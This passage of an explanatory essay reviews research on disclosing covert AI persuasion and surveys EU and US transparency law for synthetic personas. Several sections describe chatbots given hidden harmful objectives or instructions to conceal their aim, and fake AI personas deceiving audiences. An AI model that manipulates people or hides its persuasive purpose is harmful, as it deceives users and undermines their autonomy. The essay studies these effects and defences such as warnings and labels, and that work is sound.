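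The third group's card also combined several pieces of information. An order to conceal a goal is itself a reason for distrust, so a campaign that openly said "we want you to support this policy" might lose less than half of its effect. People who saw the instructions still moved by 6.3 points, so arguments can evidently work even on people who know that someone wants to persuade them.

More detailed disclosure may work better still. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out manipulative phrases during the conversation, named the tactics and explained whose interests they might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78 percent less towards the chatbot's objective. In earlier interviews with 12 users, the interface had added little when the manipulation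 was already obvious. The main experiment didn't include an honest adviser, so it can't show whether such warnings would also put people off good advice.

### A general warning and what it might cost

Operators of covert personas won't publish their instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that doesn't require the operators' cooperation. The warning explained in a few sentences that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked to a model that tried to change their views on housing or other political issues.

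The warning reduced attitude change by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60 percent). In points, the reduction was only about 2 out of 100, or about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. The two percentages differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and kind of warning before averaging, which weights the topics differently. The evidence that the warning reduces persuasion is therefore stronger than the evidence that it halves it.

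In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue for, but this had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. Reminding people that a model may be promoting one side could be enough to make them look for signs of it.

Telling participants the AI's aim in advance made no detectable difference in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. The experiments may have missed a modest effect, or a warning may matter less when the AI has a decisive fact to offer than when it is arguing about zoning, where both sides have reasonable arguments.

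Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 after the warning, which could easily be chance. However, Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in AI in general, and they didn't test whether the warning made people less willing to believe accurate information from AI. Every model in the experiments was used to persuade people, so the experiments didn't measure trust in a balanced one.

In one of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered viewers' certainty about a man's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 on the same scale, even though the video of his confession was a genuine recording of an actor. General warnings may protect people partly by making them doubt everything a little more.

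This is a particular problem with covert personas. A warning about language models won't help people who think Anna is a nurse, and a warning about fake nurses could also reduce trust in real ones.

### When people learn that an account is not what it seemed

No published experiment seems to have let people grow attached to a persona, told them it was invented and then measured how much it still persuaded them. The nearest field evidence comes from a panel on X that shows where accounts are based. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States, and the panel listed half of them as based elsewhere.

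After the panel appeared, the contradicted accounts posted 13.1 percent less than expected from the other accounts' behaviour. The drop was 29 percent for accounts in Africa and 24 percent for those in Asia, but close to zero for those in Europe, where more of the owners may simply have moved abroad. Average reposts and replies per post didn't detectably change (−1.2 percent, confidence interval −6.7 to 4.6).

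So the panel seems to have discouraged the people running the accounts without driving away their audiences. Operators may have feared suspension or decided that an exposed account was no longer worth the effort. Some may have opened new accounts, which the researchers didn't track. Audiences may not have cared about the location, or may not have seen it, because X displays it on an account's profile page and people can repost a joke without opening the profile. The researchers couldn't see who had opened it. Learning that an account's location is false is also a much smaller revelation than learning that the person is fake, and some of these accounts had an innocent explanation.

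Disclosure might not weaken a persona's influence on people who are strongly attached to it. Boerman and van Reijmersdal showed 112 Dutch children a popular YouTuber's video about fish fingers, and about half of them first saw a notice that the brand was paying him. Children who remembered the notice understood better that the video was meant to sell something. Children who understood this better also tended to have a lower opinion of the brand, unless they were strongly attached to the YouTuber.

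Only 28 children correctly remembered the notice, so this is thin evidence. Boerman and van Reijmersdal also describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. A disclosure in a sponsored episode of Oprah Winfrey's television show made viewers more sceptical of her claims about the product only if they didn't consider her highly credible. But Winfrey and the YouTuber are real people, and fans can forgive them for taking money. Anna's followers would learn that she isn't real, which could hurt her influence far more.

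### How people judge AI outreach

An AI label can damage the reputation of whoever is behind an argument, even if it doesn't make the argument less persuasive. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. The descriptions varied in whether a human or an AI would do the talking and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

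The table shows how much each feature changed people's answers on seven-point scales, with the American figure first. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Answer | Persuading instead of informing | AI instead of a human |
|---|---|---|
| The outreach threatens my freedom to decide | +0.87, +0.79 | +0.19, +0.27 |
| The outreach is acceptable | −0.50, −0.57 | −0.58, −0.55 |
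| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38, +0.40 | +0.55, +0.48 |
| Willing to take part | −0.18\*, −0.23 | +0.02\*, −0.03\* |

People felt pressured mainly by the intention to persuade them. They mostly saw the use of AI as improper, but it didn't make them less willing to have the conversation. In Britain, the negative effects of persuasive intent and AI use partly overlapped, and in the United States there was no clear interaction between them, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected persuasion by AI to provoke an especially bad reaction. People were reacting to a short description and may respond differently when talking to a chatbot.

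In the July experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for it. An honest campaign therefore risks this reaction by disclosing, while a covert operator avoids it unless someone exposes the persona.

### What the law requires, and of whom

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The United States has a patchwork of federal and state rules. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2023 would have required AI labels more generally, but neither became law. The table lists the rules most relevant to personas.

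| Rule | Who has to comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, on chatbots | Providers of AI systems meant to talk to people | Make sure people know it is AI, unless that is obvious |
| AI Act, on generators | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can recognise it |
| AI Act, on published content | Those who use AI professionally | Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest |
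| EU political advertising regulation | Sponsors, advertising firms and publishers | Label political advertisements and name the sponsor |
| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot to mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote | Disclose that it is a bot |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Companies with widely used generators | Offer visible labels and embed hidden ones |
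| New York's synthetic performer law | Those who make commercial advertisements | Disclose an AI-generated performer if they know of one |
| Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews | Businesses | Don't create, sell or knowingly buy testimonials from people who don't exist |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to start marking the output. It didn't propose postponing the duties to identify chatbots and disclose deepfakes.

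How far these rules cover Anna depends on what she posts. Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, a realistic video of her is a deepfake that her operator would have to disclose. Her written post about the vaccine might also need a label because it concerns a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act also exempts purely personal use of AI, though Emily Hart's creator would struggle to claim that exemption because he was making money.

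In the United States, a supplement company would break the Federal Trade Commission's rule if it presented Anna as a satisfied customer, and an advertisement with her face would need a disclosure in New York. Neither rule covers her opinion of a candidate. California's bot law could, but it defines a bot as an account whose actions are all, or nearly all, automated, so it may not cover an operator who chooses and uploads the posts by hand. Even if her account were automated, the law probably wouldn't cover her remark about skipping the vaccine, because the remark neither sells anything nor asks for a vote.

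The EU's political advertising regulation comes closer to the disclosure that worked in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. It requires an advertisement to show that it is political and who is paying for it. People targeted using their personal data can also learn how the sponsor selected them. But the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, and it exempts political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, which is what a covert persona's messages appear to be.

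None of these rules will make covert operators label themselves, because a label would expose the deception they rely on. The Iranian and Russian networks that Meta removed were unlikely to identify themselves and risk a European fine. A regulator must first discover that a persona is synthetic and then find someone it can penalise.

### The case for compulsory disclosure

Regulators can act against some operators, such as advertising agencies, supplement sellers and companies that rent out fake accounts, because they have names, bank accounts and customers. A disclosure rule also makes a case against them easier to prove. A regulator would only have to show that the law required a label and Anna had none, not that her remark about the vaccine was false or changed anyone's mind.

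Labels can be worthwhile even if they don't reduce persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues point out that labels can help people decide what to read, and that an effect too small for their experiment to detect could still matter across a whole population. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also take a moral argument from philosophical work on manipulation. If covert influence is wrong because it hides its purpose, people are entitled to know that purpose whether or not knowing it changes their opinion.

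One objection to labelling is that if only some AI personas are labelled, the others could look more genuine. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes earlier research on fact-checking in which labelling only some false news made the unlabelled false news seem truer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 apparent nurses are AI, and that 60 of those obey a labelling law. Of the 940 accounts without a label, 40 (about 4 percent) are fake, but a reader who assumes that every fake is labelled would expect none.

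In the earlier example of a nurse's claim about a vaccine, that mistake would raise the reader's belief from about 74 percent to 79 percent. This harm is fairly small, but it would be larger if most fakes broke the law and readers still trusted the law completely.

A stronger objection is that current rules mostly require people to disclose the wrong thing, an AI system's identity rather than its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest requiring persuasive AI systems to disclose both, and making the statement of purpose binding and open to audit because an operator could lie about it. This would suit a campaign that runs a chatbot under its own name. For a persona like Anna, the information would have to come from someone other than her operator, as it did when X published account locations. Chuai and colleagues suggest that platforms test more prominent displays of such information, while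 watching for harassment of people whose location has an innocent explanation.
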